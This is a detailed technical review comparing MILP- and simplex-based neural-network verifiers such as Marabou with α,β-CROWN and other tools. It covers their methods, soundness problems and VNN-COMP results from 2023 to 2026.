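Making a network's weights sparser can also speed up verification. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts fell from 16% to 3%, while the error rate on unmodified images barely changed. They had expected sparser weights to shrink the problem and reduce numerical trouble.

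### Solving for an optimum or only for feasibility

A MILP verifier can check whether any violation exists or compute the worst output in the region. For the two-ReLU network, the feasibility check searches for a point with y ≥ 0.6 and finds none. The optimisation minimises 0.6 − y and returns 0.1, the margin by which the property holds.

A MILP solver can verify a property by optimisation without finding the true minimum. Bunel and colleagues had Gurobi minimise the output and stop as soon as it found a negative value, since that gives a counterexample. On the 500 collision queries, this was the only one of their four MILP variants that answered every query correctly. The three feasibility variants stopped at solutions with a value of exactly zero, and some of these were not real counterexamples.

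They traced the errors to the large constants in the encoding. A solver accepts a switch as 0 if it is within a small tolerance of 0. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and the constant u is 10,000, a ReLU that the solver treats as inactive can still output 0.1. Tight bounds reduce this error, and an optimiser that stops only when it finds a clearly negative value is less likely to accept such a point.

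### The early comparisons with Reluplex

MIPVerify's best-known result is a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude over Reluplex. The task was to find the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a digit as a chosen wrong one, on two networks with only 20 units per hidden layer. Tjeng and colleagues ran each of their own searches to completion, but took Reluplex's times from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Reluplex averaged 38 seconds to 6 minutes on the two-layer network, depending on the target class, and 4.7 to 12.6 hours on the three-layer one.

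The two sets of measurements used the same networks and task but different machines. Weng and colleagues used a single thread, while MIPVerify ran on eight virtual processors at a similar clock speed. Even after allowing for a full eightfold speedup from parallel search, MIPVerify would still be more than ten times faster. The task also favoured MILP, because an optimiser can minimise the change directly, whereas a solver that only returns SAT or UNSAT has to find the minimum through repeated queries. The image networks had 784 inputs, compared with five for the ACAS Xu networks on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex.

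Weng and colleagues' own method, an early form of bound propagation, took about 3 milliseconds per image on the two-layer network, but it could prove robustness only up to roughly 40% of the true distance. In 2018, MILP was therefore a practical way to get exact answers on networks like these, and complete GPU verifiers did not yet exist.

On ACAS Xu the order was reversed. Bunel and colleagues ran all the methods themselves on 188 queries, allowing each query one processor core, 20 gigabytes of memory and two hours. Reluplex solved 79%, more than any other existing method they tried, including a MILP encoding solved with Gurobi that used bounds from the triangle relaxation. Their own branch-and-bound method, which split the input region, solved 98% within an hour and reached 79% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

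This comparison used the same queries, hardware and limits for each method, but different linear-programming solvers. In the longer version of the study, Bunel and colleagues warn that Reluplex ran on GLPK while the MILP encoding used Gurobi. Reluplex won despite this disadvantage, although running on a single core also prevented Gurobi from searching in parallel. On a sample of 20 queries, the MILP method took 0.017 seconds per subproblem and Reluplex took 0.30, so slow steps do not explain the MILP method's loss. A likelier cause is that it computed its bounds only once, over a wide input region. Another method in the study split ReLUs as Planet did but recomputed every bound after each split, and it solved far more queries than Planet.

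The longer version added digit classifiers with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, on which Reluplex timed out at 100 seconds on every easy query. The study defined "easy" as solvable by the MILP method within 100 seconds, which guaranteed that method a perfect score, but Reluplex's score of zero is still informative.

In the same experiments, one of the new branch-and-bound methods used the same initial bounds as the MILP encoding and also solved its linear programs with Gurobi, so the two differed mainly in their search. With an hour per query, the new method did better on the larger network at every level of difficulty. On the smaller network, it did better on easy queries, but the MILP solver did slightly better on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that their rule for choosing which ReLU to split on became unreliable deep in the search tree.

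The MILP method also came first on 81 queries about very small networks in which the units in each layer were highly correlated. In such networks, fixing one ReLU changes the bounds on many others, and a rule that scores each ReLU separately does not account for this. All 81 properties were true, but Reluplex reported counterexamples to several.

The speed ratios no longer matter much. Marabou replaced Reluplex and has a tighter relaxation and a different search, so a 100-fold or 1,000-fold speedup over Reluplex does not show how a solver would compare with Marabou. Later work has not settled the question either. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers but excluded Reluplex, because Marabou had superseded it, and MIPVerify, because the software framework used to select verifiers did not support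 robustness queries in MIPVerify. The findings about tight bounds and unstable ReLUs remain more relevant because they concern the encoding and apply to any verifier that uses it.

### MILP inside other verifiers

None of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 is a pure MILP verifier. This shows that nobody entered one, which is weaker evidence against MILP than a defeat would be. Researchers still use the method. BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), builds on MIPVerify's encoding to check the regions around several images together. It uses one MILP to bound the early layers, another to verify the batch and a third to recheck any image that looks vulnerable.

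Some verifiers in the competition still use MILP as a component. α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks, Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, includes it among its techniques, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass subproblems to a MILP solver under certain conditions. Six of the thirteen tool descriptions mention a Gurobi licence, two of them as optional, but tools don't always use Gurobi for MILP. NeuralSAT, for example, uses it for linear programs.

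This mixing goes back at least to the 2021 contest, described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). α,β-CROWN used Gurobi to compute the tightest possible ranges for as many hidden units as time allowed, much like the slow option in MIPVerify. It bounded the remaining units on the GPU and then started its own search. It needed a Gurobi licence for four of the nine benchmarks it entered. Its team found MILP helpful on some benchmarks even though the GPU machine had a weak CPU.

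Marabou's 2021 entry first tightened the bounds with DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation. Then some of its processors solved a MILP encoding of the query with Gurobi, while the others ran Marabou's own new complete procedure. Because the entry's score measures the combination, the score alone does not show how much the simplex-based search contributed.

Comparing SMT with MILP partly means comparing modes of the same tools, and a Marabou user can switch between the two without changing verifier.

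## The case for simplex-based SMT solvers

Wu and colleagues, who develop Marabou, present it as a general constraint solver, useful for many kinds of question about a network, rather than as the fastest verifier. They acknowledge that GPU tools such as α,β-CROWN were well ahead of it in the 2023 competition, especially on larger networks, although Marabou came second. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues add that users should be able to check a verifier's answers. They argue that most verifiers put scalability ahead of reliability, and they built PICID, an extension of Marabou, to make reliable verification faster. Guy Katz and Clark Barrett worked on both papers and on *Reluplex*.

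### Robustness as one query among many

Marabou stores a query as variables with bounds, linear equations, and non-linear constraints such as ReLUs. Most of these come from the network file, but the user can add more constraints on any variable using Python or C++.

One group used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They encoded a copy of the robot's steering network for each time step, then added constraints that tied each copy's chosen action to the state the next copy receives and made the last state equal to the first. A SAT answer therefore describes a loop. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou found loops where gradient-based searches had found none, and that some of these loops also occurred in the real world.

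Researchers also used Marabou to analyze Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. They checked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Graph neural networks are hard to express in ONNX, the usual file format, so the researchers wrote Decima's constraints by hand. Marabou proved that misstating resources would not help for most of the job profiles they examined and found violations for some. Other researchers call Marabou repeatedly inside a larger procedure, for example to find a set of input features that guarantees the network's answer whatever values the other features take.

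The standard query language, VNN-LIB, could express few such questions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), which Katz, Isac and Wu co-wrote, points out that a query could refer to only one network and could not mention hidden units. Even robustness, which takes one line of mathematics to define, required a file of a couple of thousand lines for a digit classifier.

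### From query to answer

Marabou starts by simplifying the query. It propagates bounds forward and backward through all the constraints and replaces a ReLU with a linear constraint if the bounds fix its phase. It also merges variables that must be equal and removes constants. Each remaining ReLU gets an extra variable a = h − z, its output minus its input, which is never negative. The active phase is then equivalent to a ≤ 0 and the inactive phase to h ≤ 0, so a case split only changes the bound on one variable. Adding an equation instead would force the simplex engine to recompute its table of equations from scratch. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding new equations cut the engine's running time by over 50%.

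Marabou then runs bound propagation, which requires the network's layer structure. It infers the layers from the constraints, so it can also use bound propagation on hand-written queries such as the robot's. The default method, DeepPoly, resembles the bound propagation in α,β-CROWN but sets each lower line's slope to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule instead of tuning it.

The linear solver then looks for a point that satisfies all the relaxed constraints. By default this solver is Marabou's own simplex engine. Users can build Marabou with Gurobi instead, and its package page recommends this for the best running times. Published results for Marabou may therefore depend on Gurobi. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list a Gurobi licence for that year's Marabou entry, although the Marabou team describes the licence as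 optional.

If the relaxed constraints have a solution, some ReLUs will usually have the wrong output. Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, tries to reduce the sum of these errors to zero. The relaxation already requires h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so the error of one ReLU is

min(h, h − z)

which is zero exactly when the ReLU behaves correctly. A sum of such minimums is not linear. DeepSoI therefore guesses a phase for every ReLU, which selects either h or h − z, and asks the linear solver to minimise the resulting sum. It then changes some of the guesses at random and tries again, favouring changes that lower the sum. If the sum reaches zero, the solver has found a counterexample.

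For the two-ReLU network with y ≥ 0.6, guessing that h1 is active and h2 inactive gives the sum

(h1 − x − 0.5) + h2

Its minimum is 0.1, at x = 0, h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0. The other three guesses give minimums of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, so no counterexample exists.

A large network has too many combinations to try, and a positive minimum for one doesn't rule out the others. When DeepSoI stops making progress, Marabou splits the problem on the ReLU that it estimates has the most influence on the sum. Each half then goes through bound propagation, the linear solver and DeepSoI again. In 2026, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* still described this splitting rule as the state of the art within Marabou.

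Marabou runs on a single thread by default. It can also run several workers in parallel, each attempting the whole query with a different random seed, which the developers recommend for fewer than about 30 threads. For larger machines, it has a split-and-conquer mode that divides the query into parts and gives each a time limit. Any part that times out is divided again, with a longer limit. The mode splits the input region if the network has ten inputs or fewer, and otherwise splits on ReLUs.

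### Three claims that evidence could refute

The developers' case comes down to claims about the range of queries, proofs and exactness.

**Range of queries.** Marabou should be able to decide any Boolean combination of linear constraints over any variables in the query, including hidden units and the inputs and outputs of several networks. Isac and colleagues describe PICID as complete for any property in quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, the formal name for such combinations. The claim would be false if the solver could not accept such a query, or could not settle it however long it ran.

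This may not be an advantage over other verifiers, because any Boolean combination can be rewritten as a list of alternatives joined by "or", and a user can give each alternative to a simpler verifier as a separate query. PICID currently requires this because it has no native support for "or", so Isac and colleagues split each property in a digit-recognition benchmark into nine queries. However, the number of alternatives can grow exponentially, and a simpler verifier may still not accept constraints on hidden units. The advantage would disappear if α,β-CROWN could answer the same queries after modest re-encoding.

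When Marabou answers UNSAT, it can produce a proof that another program can check. Each leaf of the proof's tree of case splits has a Farkas certificate, which is a list of multipliers for combining the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

The claim is already false in that broad form. Marabou 2.0's proof mode supports only six of its twelve types of non-linear constraint, including ReLU but not sigmoid or softmax. It also does not work with split-and-conquer (Isac, 2026, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*). PICID can produce proofs in parallel, but only for ReLU networks, and the proofs do not cover preprocessing. If preprocessing alone settles a query, PICID produces no proof. The narrower claim still to be tested is that PICID can prove its other UNSAT answers on ReLU networks, assuming that preprocessing made no mistake.

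A Marabou proof may also be too large to be of much practical use, even if it is correct. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so checking it could take more memory or time than is available.

The simplex method handles linear constraints exactly. It either finds a point that satisfies them all or shows that none exists, whereas bound propagation may stop early with a weaker bound.

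The method is exact only if its arithmetic is. Marabou's solver uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and PICID switches to arbitrary precision only when it converts certificates into its final proof format. A wrong answer caused by rounding in the linear solver would show that the program itself is not exact. Isac and colleagues report a likely case, in which PICID returned UNSAT for a query that Marabou found to be SAT. Using Gurobi does not remove the problem. After the 2024 competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's entry could give wrong answers on vision transformers, because Gurobi reported that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected.

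The weaker claim, that simplex-based solvers make fewer such errors than GPU tools, needs a comparison of error rates. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers analyze networks using real numbers while deployed networks compute in floating point, so even an exact solver's proof may not hold for the deployed network.

### Hardware, licence and interfaces

Marabou needs neither a GPU nor a commercial licence. It is open source under a modified BSD licence, runs on Linux and macOS, and installs from the Python Package Index with a single command. It also needs little memory. When Wu and colleagues ran it on 745 queries from four applications, using one core and no external solver, its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for an early version.

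These advantages are real but smaller than they first appear. α,β-CROWN also runs on a CPU, though much more slowly, and it needs Gurobi only for some benchmarks. Marabou, in turn, runs somewhat slower without Gurobi. Marabou's Python and C++ interfaces are probably more distinctive, because they let users build queries that no standard file format can express.

### Maintenance and use in 2025 and 2026

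Marabou last appears in the competition tables in 2024, and that entry may have used older code, because Brix and colleagues list the same source code version for it that Wu and colleagues list for the 2023 entry. The competition therefore provides no direct evidence of Marabou's ranking in 2025 or 2026, which can only be inferred from earlier results. Research papers provide some direct comparisons between solvers. On ACAS Xu, for instance, Isac and colleagues found that NeuralSAT solved more queries than PICID, and solved them faster.

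The released package has changed little. In November 2025 it was still at version 2.0.0, with ready-made builds only for Python 3.8 to 3.11. Isac's July 2026 workshop tutorial describes the documentation for the Python interface as outdated.

Research on the solver was much more active. PICID connected Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, so that Marabou could learn from each contradiction which combinations of phases to avoid. This completed a change that Wu and colleagues had described in 2024 as under way. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, a collaboration between researchers from the Marabou and α,β-CROWN teams, tested a new splitting method in both tools.

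*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) then extended the version of Marabou with PICID. Before the search starts, the method fixes each unstable ReLU in one phase and then the other, and records which phases this forces on other ReLUs. The solver uses these records to rule out impossible combinations and to shorten the clauses it learns from contradictions. With a 20-minute limit per query, the method raised the number of ACAS Xu queries proved UNSAT from 99 to 124, out of 163. Davis and Wu also added it to α,β-CROWN, so it gives Marabou no lasting advantage over that tool.

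Vehicle, a language for stating properties of systems that contain neural networks, is the clearest sign that Marabou is used outside research on the solver itself. In June 2026, Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* listed Marabou as the only supported verifier, with others under consideration. Wu and colleagues attribute the choice to Marabou's richer and more flexible syntax. Isac's tutorial also cites a 2026 industrial case study on a wildfire-detection system and earlier work on robot controllers and network congestion control.

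Much of this use comes from people close to the project. Several of Vehicle's developers and the lead author of the wildfire study are co-authors of the *Marabou 2.0* paper. Citations show wider interest. By March 2026, Scopus had counted 439 citations of *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper by Katz, Huang and colleagues that first described the tool, and 30 of the *Marabou 2.0* paper. But developers of rival verifiers cite these papers too, so the counts are weak evidence of how many people run the program. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 supports calling Marabou an active research tool, but it does not establish how many engineers use it in routine work.

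## Competition results from 2020 to 2026

Marabou came second in VNN-COMP in 2023 and third in 2024, and it has not appeared in the results since. Its second place depends on 200 answers for which it had no valid proof, and in 2024 the organisers counted 403 of its answers as wrong or as lacking a counterexample. It could still place near the top because of the scoring rules.

### How the scoring works

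The organisers run every tool on the team's choice of equal-cost Amazon machines. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists Marabou on the CPU machine, which has 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, and α,β-CROWN on a GPU machine. Each team kept its choice in 2024. The ranking therefore compares what the tools achieve for the same money, which is useful to someone renting hardware, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the machine.

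A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit. The rules cap the sum of these limits at six hours per benchmark, so a benchmark with many queries allows little time for each. ACAS Xu has 186 queries with 116 seconds each, and safeNLP, which concerns sentence classifiers, has 1,080 queries with 20 seconds each. The results therefore show what a tool can settle in seconds or minutes, but not what it could settle in an overnight search.

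A correct SAT or UNSAT answer earns 10 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct answers. Answering faster within the time limit earns no bonus.

The organisers then add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. A negative total counts as 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 18 queries has the same weight as one with 1,080. Because of the rescaling, a tool's score can fall from one year to the next when a rival improves.

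The 2023 ACAS Xu results show how strongly the penalty affects a score. nnenum, a CPU-based verifier from Stony Brook University, solved all 186 queries and scored 100. Marabou solved 181 and scored 97.3. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, solved 185 but scored 91.4, below Marabou, because the organisers counted its remaining answer as wrong or unsupported.

Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that answered UNSAT receive the penalty. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, an UNSAT answer counts as correct, whether or not the tool had a valid argument for it. Tools do not have to submit proofs, although the organisers have named requiring them as a long-term goal.

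The teams also influence what the contest measures. They choose their tools' parameters before the final queries are public, and they can propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several, including nn4sys and the vision-transformer benchmark, and the Marabou team proposed dist-shift. Since 2024 the teams have also voted on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half the teams enter the regular track, and the others form an extended track with its own ranking.

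### Marabou and the winner by year

The contest has run every year since 2020, but the early totals are on a different scale. The organisers introduced common file formats and equal-cost machines in 2021, then a standard counterexample format and fully automated evaluation in 2022. In 2023 they dropped a bonus for speed and raised the penalty for wrong answers. The totals since then are calculated in comparable ways, but they cover a different set of benchmarks each year.

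The table gives each year's main ranking, which since 2024 has been the regular track ranking. The maximum score is 100 times the number of benchmarks.

| Year | Highest possible score | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 2nd, 594.1 | 1st, 930.9 |
| 2024 | 1,200 | 3rd, 751.0 | 1st, 1200.0 |
| 2025 | 1,600 | not in the results | 1st, 1566.9 |
| 2026 | 2,400 | not in the results | 1st, 2344.0 |

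Marabou got 59% of the possible points in 2023 and 63% in 2024. The small rise is weak evidence that the tool improved, since half of the 2024 benchmarks did not count towards the 2023 ranking. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1200.0 in 2024 because it was the best tool, or tied for best, on every regular benchmark.

### The 2023 benchmarks one by one

The next table shows how many queries each of the two tools solved in 2023.

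| Benchmark | Networks | Marabou | α,β-CROWN | Marabou's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collins-rul-cnn | Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 181 | 185 | 97.3 |
| dist-shift | Digit classifier with realistic image distortions | 60 | 72 | 83.3 |
| tllverifybench | Synthetic networks with two inputs | 22 | 32 | 68.8 |
| cgan | Image generators with five inputs | 13 | 21 | 61.9 |
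| traffic-signs | Sign classifiers with binary weights | 19 | 42 | 45.2 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 3 | 15 | 20.0 |
| nn4sys | Components of databases | 34 | 194 | 17.5 |
| ml4acopf | Power-grid control | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 200 (later found unsound) | 79 | 100 |

Marabou had its best results on the aircraft benchmarks. On collins-rul-cnn, it was one of four tools that solved every query. On ACAS Xu, for most of the queries that took more than a moment, Marabou needed 7 to 8 seconds, α,β-CROWN 1 to 3 and nnenum less than one. Marabou lost no points for being slower, because nearly all of its answers arrived within the time limit, though one took 106 seconds. It left five queries unsolved, which α,β-CROWN solved in 7 to 59 seconds each and nnenum in less than 5 seconds each, on the same type of machine that Marabou used.

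Marabou's largest shortfall was on nn4sys, where it solved 160 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN. Other tools also trailed α,β-CROWN there. NeuralSAT, which learns from contradictions as SMT solvers do, solved 83 queries, and PyRAT, a French verifier that ran on the CPU machine that year, solved 40. This gap therefore reflects α,β-CROWN's lead over the whole field on a benchmark from its own team. The VGGNet16 result reflects worse on Marabou, because nnenum proved 14 properties without a GPU, while Marabou proved 2 and found one counterexample.

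The results also can't be fully explained by which team proposed each benchmark. The Marabou team proposed dist-shift, but Marabou solved 60 queries on it, while α,β-CROWN solved 72 and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved 71.

Marabou was much closer to α,β-CROWN at finding counterexamples than at proving properties. Leaving out the vision transformers, it found 128 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 151 (85% as many) and proved 266 properties (UNSAT answers) to α,β-CROWN's 491 (54% as many). The nn4sys benchmark accounts for 160 of the 225 missing proofs. The pattern is clearest on the cgan benchmark, where both tools found 13 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved eight properties and Marabou proved none. This difference matters because attacks can often find counterexamples without a verifier, while proving a property requires one.

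### The vision-transformer error

Only Marabou and α,β-CROWN have results for the vision transformer benchmark. Marabou returned UNSAT on all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN on 79, so Marabou scored 100 points and α,β-CROWN scored 39.5. This was the only benchmark on which Marabou beat every other tool.

The Gurobi error mentioned earlier, which the α,β-CROWN team found after the 2023 competition, affected these results. Vision transformers multiply variables together and use the softmax function, so they are not made only of linear layers and ReLUs. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou's entry first ran bound propagation on these networks and then passed the query to Gurobi. The fault therefore came from using an external solver and is not evidence about the accuracy of Marabou's own simplex engine, although a user of the 2023 entry would still have received a false guarantee.

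The benchmark could not expose the error because its queries had been selected to be hard. The selection excluded every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that simple bound propagation could verify, then drew 100 queries for each of two networks from the rest. Under the competition rules, an UNSAT answer counts as wrong only if some tool produces a counterexample, and neither tool did. A program that always answered UNSAT would also have scored 100. Brix and colleagues added a warning to the 2024 description of the benchmark that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

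Many of Marabou's 200 answers were probably still true, since α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the benchmark's 200 queries two years later. But an UNSAT answer is useful only if the verifier has ruled out every counterexample, and Marabou's entry had not reliably done so on these networks.

The published 2023 ranking still includes the 100 points. Removing them is a simple calculation, which the organisers did not carry out in their report:

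594.1 − 100 = 494.1

PyRAT (585.5) and NeuralSAT (547.0) have no results for the vision transformers, so their scores stay the same and Marabou falls to fourth place, still ahead of nnenum (441.9). α,β-CROWN becomes the only tool with points on the benchmark, so its score there rises from 39.5 to 100 and its total from 930.9 to 991.4.

This calculation gives Marabou no credit for the vision transformers, but a sound version might have proved some of those queries. To keep second place, it would have needed at least 73 correct answers and no wrong ones, almost as many as α,β-CROWN's 79. It would have needed 42 to stay ahead of NeuralSAT. Fourth place is the best estimate from the valid results, though a repaired entry might have ranked higher.

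Marabou also places second in an alternative ranking in the 2023 report, which penalises tools for counterexamples with missing or incorrect network outputs. It scores 531.6 points in that ranking. Without the vision transformers, it scores 431.6, behind NeuralSAT at 469.6 and nnenum at 441.9.

The same gap in the rules affected another tool in 2025. That year's benchmarks included 200 robustness queries about image classifiers with 100 classes. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, received credit for proving 190 of them. Kaulen and colleagues published a second set of results that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. In that version, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. High UNSAT counts are therefore most convincing on benchmarks that contain known counterexamples, and the organisers have since added such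 benchmarks, including SoundnessBench.

### Third place and 403 penalties in 2024

The 2024 regular track had twelve benchmarks. PyRAT came second with 1000.8 points, ahead of Marabou with 751.0, nnenum with 572.5 and NNV with 530.0. All four ran on the machine without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN and the three lowest-ranked tools chose a GPU machine.

Marabou solved 1,394 queries, compared with 2,285 for α,β-CROWN, 1,760 for PyRAT and 1,398 for nnenum. As in 2023, it was relatively better at finding counterexamples than at proving queries UNSAT. It found 71% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and gave 53% as many correct UNSAT answers.

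It also received 403 penalties, more than any other tool. NeuralSAT had 281, CORA (a verifier from the Technical University of Munich) had 101, nnenum had 2, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT had none. The organisers' count combines wrong answers with SAT answers that lacked a valid counterexample. A missing or invalid counterexample may come from a fault in the program that writes the result file rather than an error by the verifier itself.

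Most of Marabou's penalties must have come from a few benchmarks. It got 88.2 of its 751.0 points on ACAS Xu, where it had one penalty. To get the other 662.8 points, it must have scored above zero on at least seven of the other eleven benchmarks, since each is worth at most 100 points. A tool scores above zero on a benchmark only if it has more than fifteen correct answers for every penalty. Marabou had 1,394 correct answers in total, so it had at most 92 penalties on the benchmarks where it scored above zero. The other 311 or more penalties were on at most four benchmarks, where it scored zero.

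Marabou's penalties in 2024 more likely came from the benchmarks that were new to the scoring that year. These included safeNLP and two sets of image classifiers, with 100 and 200 classes. Marabou had no penalties in 2023, and the 2023 and 2024 competition reports list the same version of its source code. This evidence is only circumstantial. For example, Marabou also received one penalty on ACAS Xu, which was not new.

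Some of the 403 answers were probably wrong in substance, rather than real violations for which Marabou failed to deliver a valid counterexample. If all 403 were real violations, Marabou would have detected 1,107 in total, including the 704 that the organisers accepted. α,β-CROWN found 993 with no penalties and had the best score on every benchmark, so it is hard to believe that it missed more than a hundred violations that Marabou detected. If all 403 answers were wrong, more than a fifth of Marabou's definite answers that year were wrong. The totals are not enough to determine how many of the 403 were wrong.

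Even if all 403 answers were counted as correct, Marabou would have solved 1,797 queries, slightly more than PyRAT but 488 fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN.

Faults in other entries may also have helped Marabou to third place. Brix and colleagues note that NeuralSAT and CORA received penalties for correct results in an unexpected format, and they report corrected scores separately from the main ranking. The note does not mention Marabou. NeuralSAT had results on eight benchmarks but scored 0 in the main ranking. To overtake Marabou, it would have needed to average almost 94 points on those eight. This is high but possible, since NeuralSAT averaged 89 over sixteen benchmarks the following year. Marabou's third place in the main ranking may therefore not hold under the corrected scores.

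Marabou has no results in the 2024 extended track, which included the vision transformers.

### 2025 and 2026 without Marabou

In their sections on participants, neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Ladner and colleagues explain Marabou's absence. One team entered in 2025 and withdrew during the evaluation, but that year's report does not name it. Haoze Wu, who was on the Marabou team in 2023 and 2024, stayed involved in the competition as a co-author of its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports.

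Marabou's rank in those years can only be inferred, and the field has changed since it last competed. The leading four tools in the 2026 regular track were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |

Penalties put NeuralSAT in fourth place, behind PyRAT. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 queries, but 86 of its answers were counted as wrong, which reduced its score on that benchmark to 0. Without those penalties, it would have scored 89.2 points there and finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

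Vibecheck, new in 2026, solved 98% as many queries as α,β-CROWN. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Its techniques include bound propagation with adjustable slopes and a GPU branch-and-bound solver. A small team can now produce a competitive GPU verifier much faster than the α,β-CROWN team did, so a tool that performs only as well as it did in 2023 is less likely to keep a high rank.

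The established tools also improved. PyRAT came third in 2025 on the CPU machine and moved to a GPU machine for 2026. It solved 40 nn4sys queries in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The eight highest-placed tools in 2026 all ran on GPU machines, while in 2024 the tools in second to fifth place all ran on machines without a GPU.

These changes suggest that the Marabou entry of 2023 or 2024 would rank lower today. It is unclear how the current version would rank, because its developers have since added clause learning and new ways of splitting, and no competition has tested either.

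### Small networks

ACAS Xu is the best benchmark for following progress on small networks. Each edition from 2023 to 2026 used 186 queries about the same 45 networks. The table shows how many queries each tool solved.

| Tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 182 | 184 | 185 | 186 |
| nnenum | 186 | 185 | 186 | 183 |
| NNV | 95 | 97 | 110 | 177 |
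| Marabou | 181 | 179 | – | – |

Vibecheck also solved all 186 in 2026, so three tools had a perfect result. Marabou's 1,810 points from 2023 would have put it sixth on this benchmark in 2026, just behind NeuralSAT, if conditions were otherwise the same. On other small benchmarks in 2026, seven tools solved all 62 queries of collins-rul-cnn, and six solved all 72 of dist-shift, where Marabou had solved 60.

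SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. The other 94 seem to need splitting, which several verifiers can now do within two minutes per query. The verifier nnenum solved the full set without a GPU in 2023 and again in 2025.

Marabou did well on small networks but never led the other tools. In its best valid result, on collins-rul-cnn, it and three other tools each solved every query. On ACAS Xu, other verifiers solved every query that Marabou missed. Marabou could still be a reasonable choice for a network of this size, since it solved 181 of 186 queries, but the reason to prefer it would have to be something the competition did not score, such as a checkable proof or support for a query that other tools cannot accept.

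## What causes the gap: hardware, the simplex engine or the search

A competition score depends on the hardware, the method of computing bounds, the search method and the rest of the software, so any of these could explain why α,β-CROWN proves a property that Marabou cannot. No published experiment swaps these parts one at a time between the two tools, but several comparisons hold some of them fixed. They suggest that solving linear programs hurts Marabou's performance on large networks more than the lack of a GPU or the SMT-style search does.

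### The missing GPU

Most GPU teams choose a machine with 32 processor threads, 128 gigabytes of memory and an A10G graphics card with 24 gigabytes of its own. For the same price, a team without a GPU gets 64 threads and 256 gigabytes of memory.

PyRAT ran on the CPU machine in 2025 and placed third. Kaulen and colleagues ranked it well ahead of CORA, which batched its operations on a GPU. PyRAT found 94% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and proved 72% as many properties. On the 2024 benchmarks, Marabou's corresponding figures were 71% and 53%. PyRAT also outscored Marabou in 2024, when both used the CPU machine, so the lack of a GPU cannot explain Marabou's lower score.

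The same was true in 2023 without Marabou's unsound answers on vision transformers. Wu and colleagues' description of Marabou as the highest-scoring CPU verifier that year is correct only if those answers are counted.

nnenum, another CPU tool, placed eleventh in 2026, mostly for reasons other than its hardware. It has results on only 12 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On one set of image classifiers it proved 21 properties to α,β-CROWN's 25, but it found 1 counterexample where α,β-CROWN found 127. SuperSimple, which ran on the same CPU machine and never splits a query, found 126 of them. It finished two places above nnenum, with results on 16 benchmarks.

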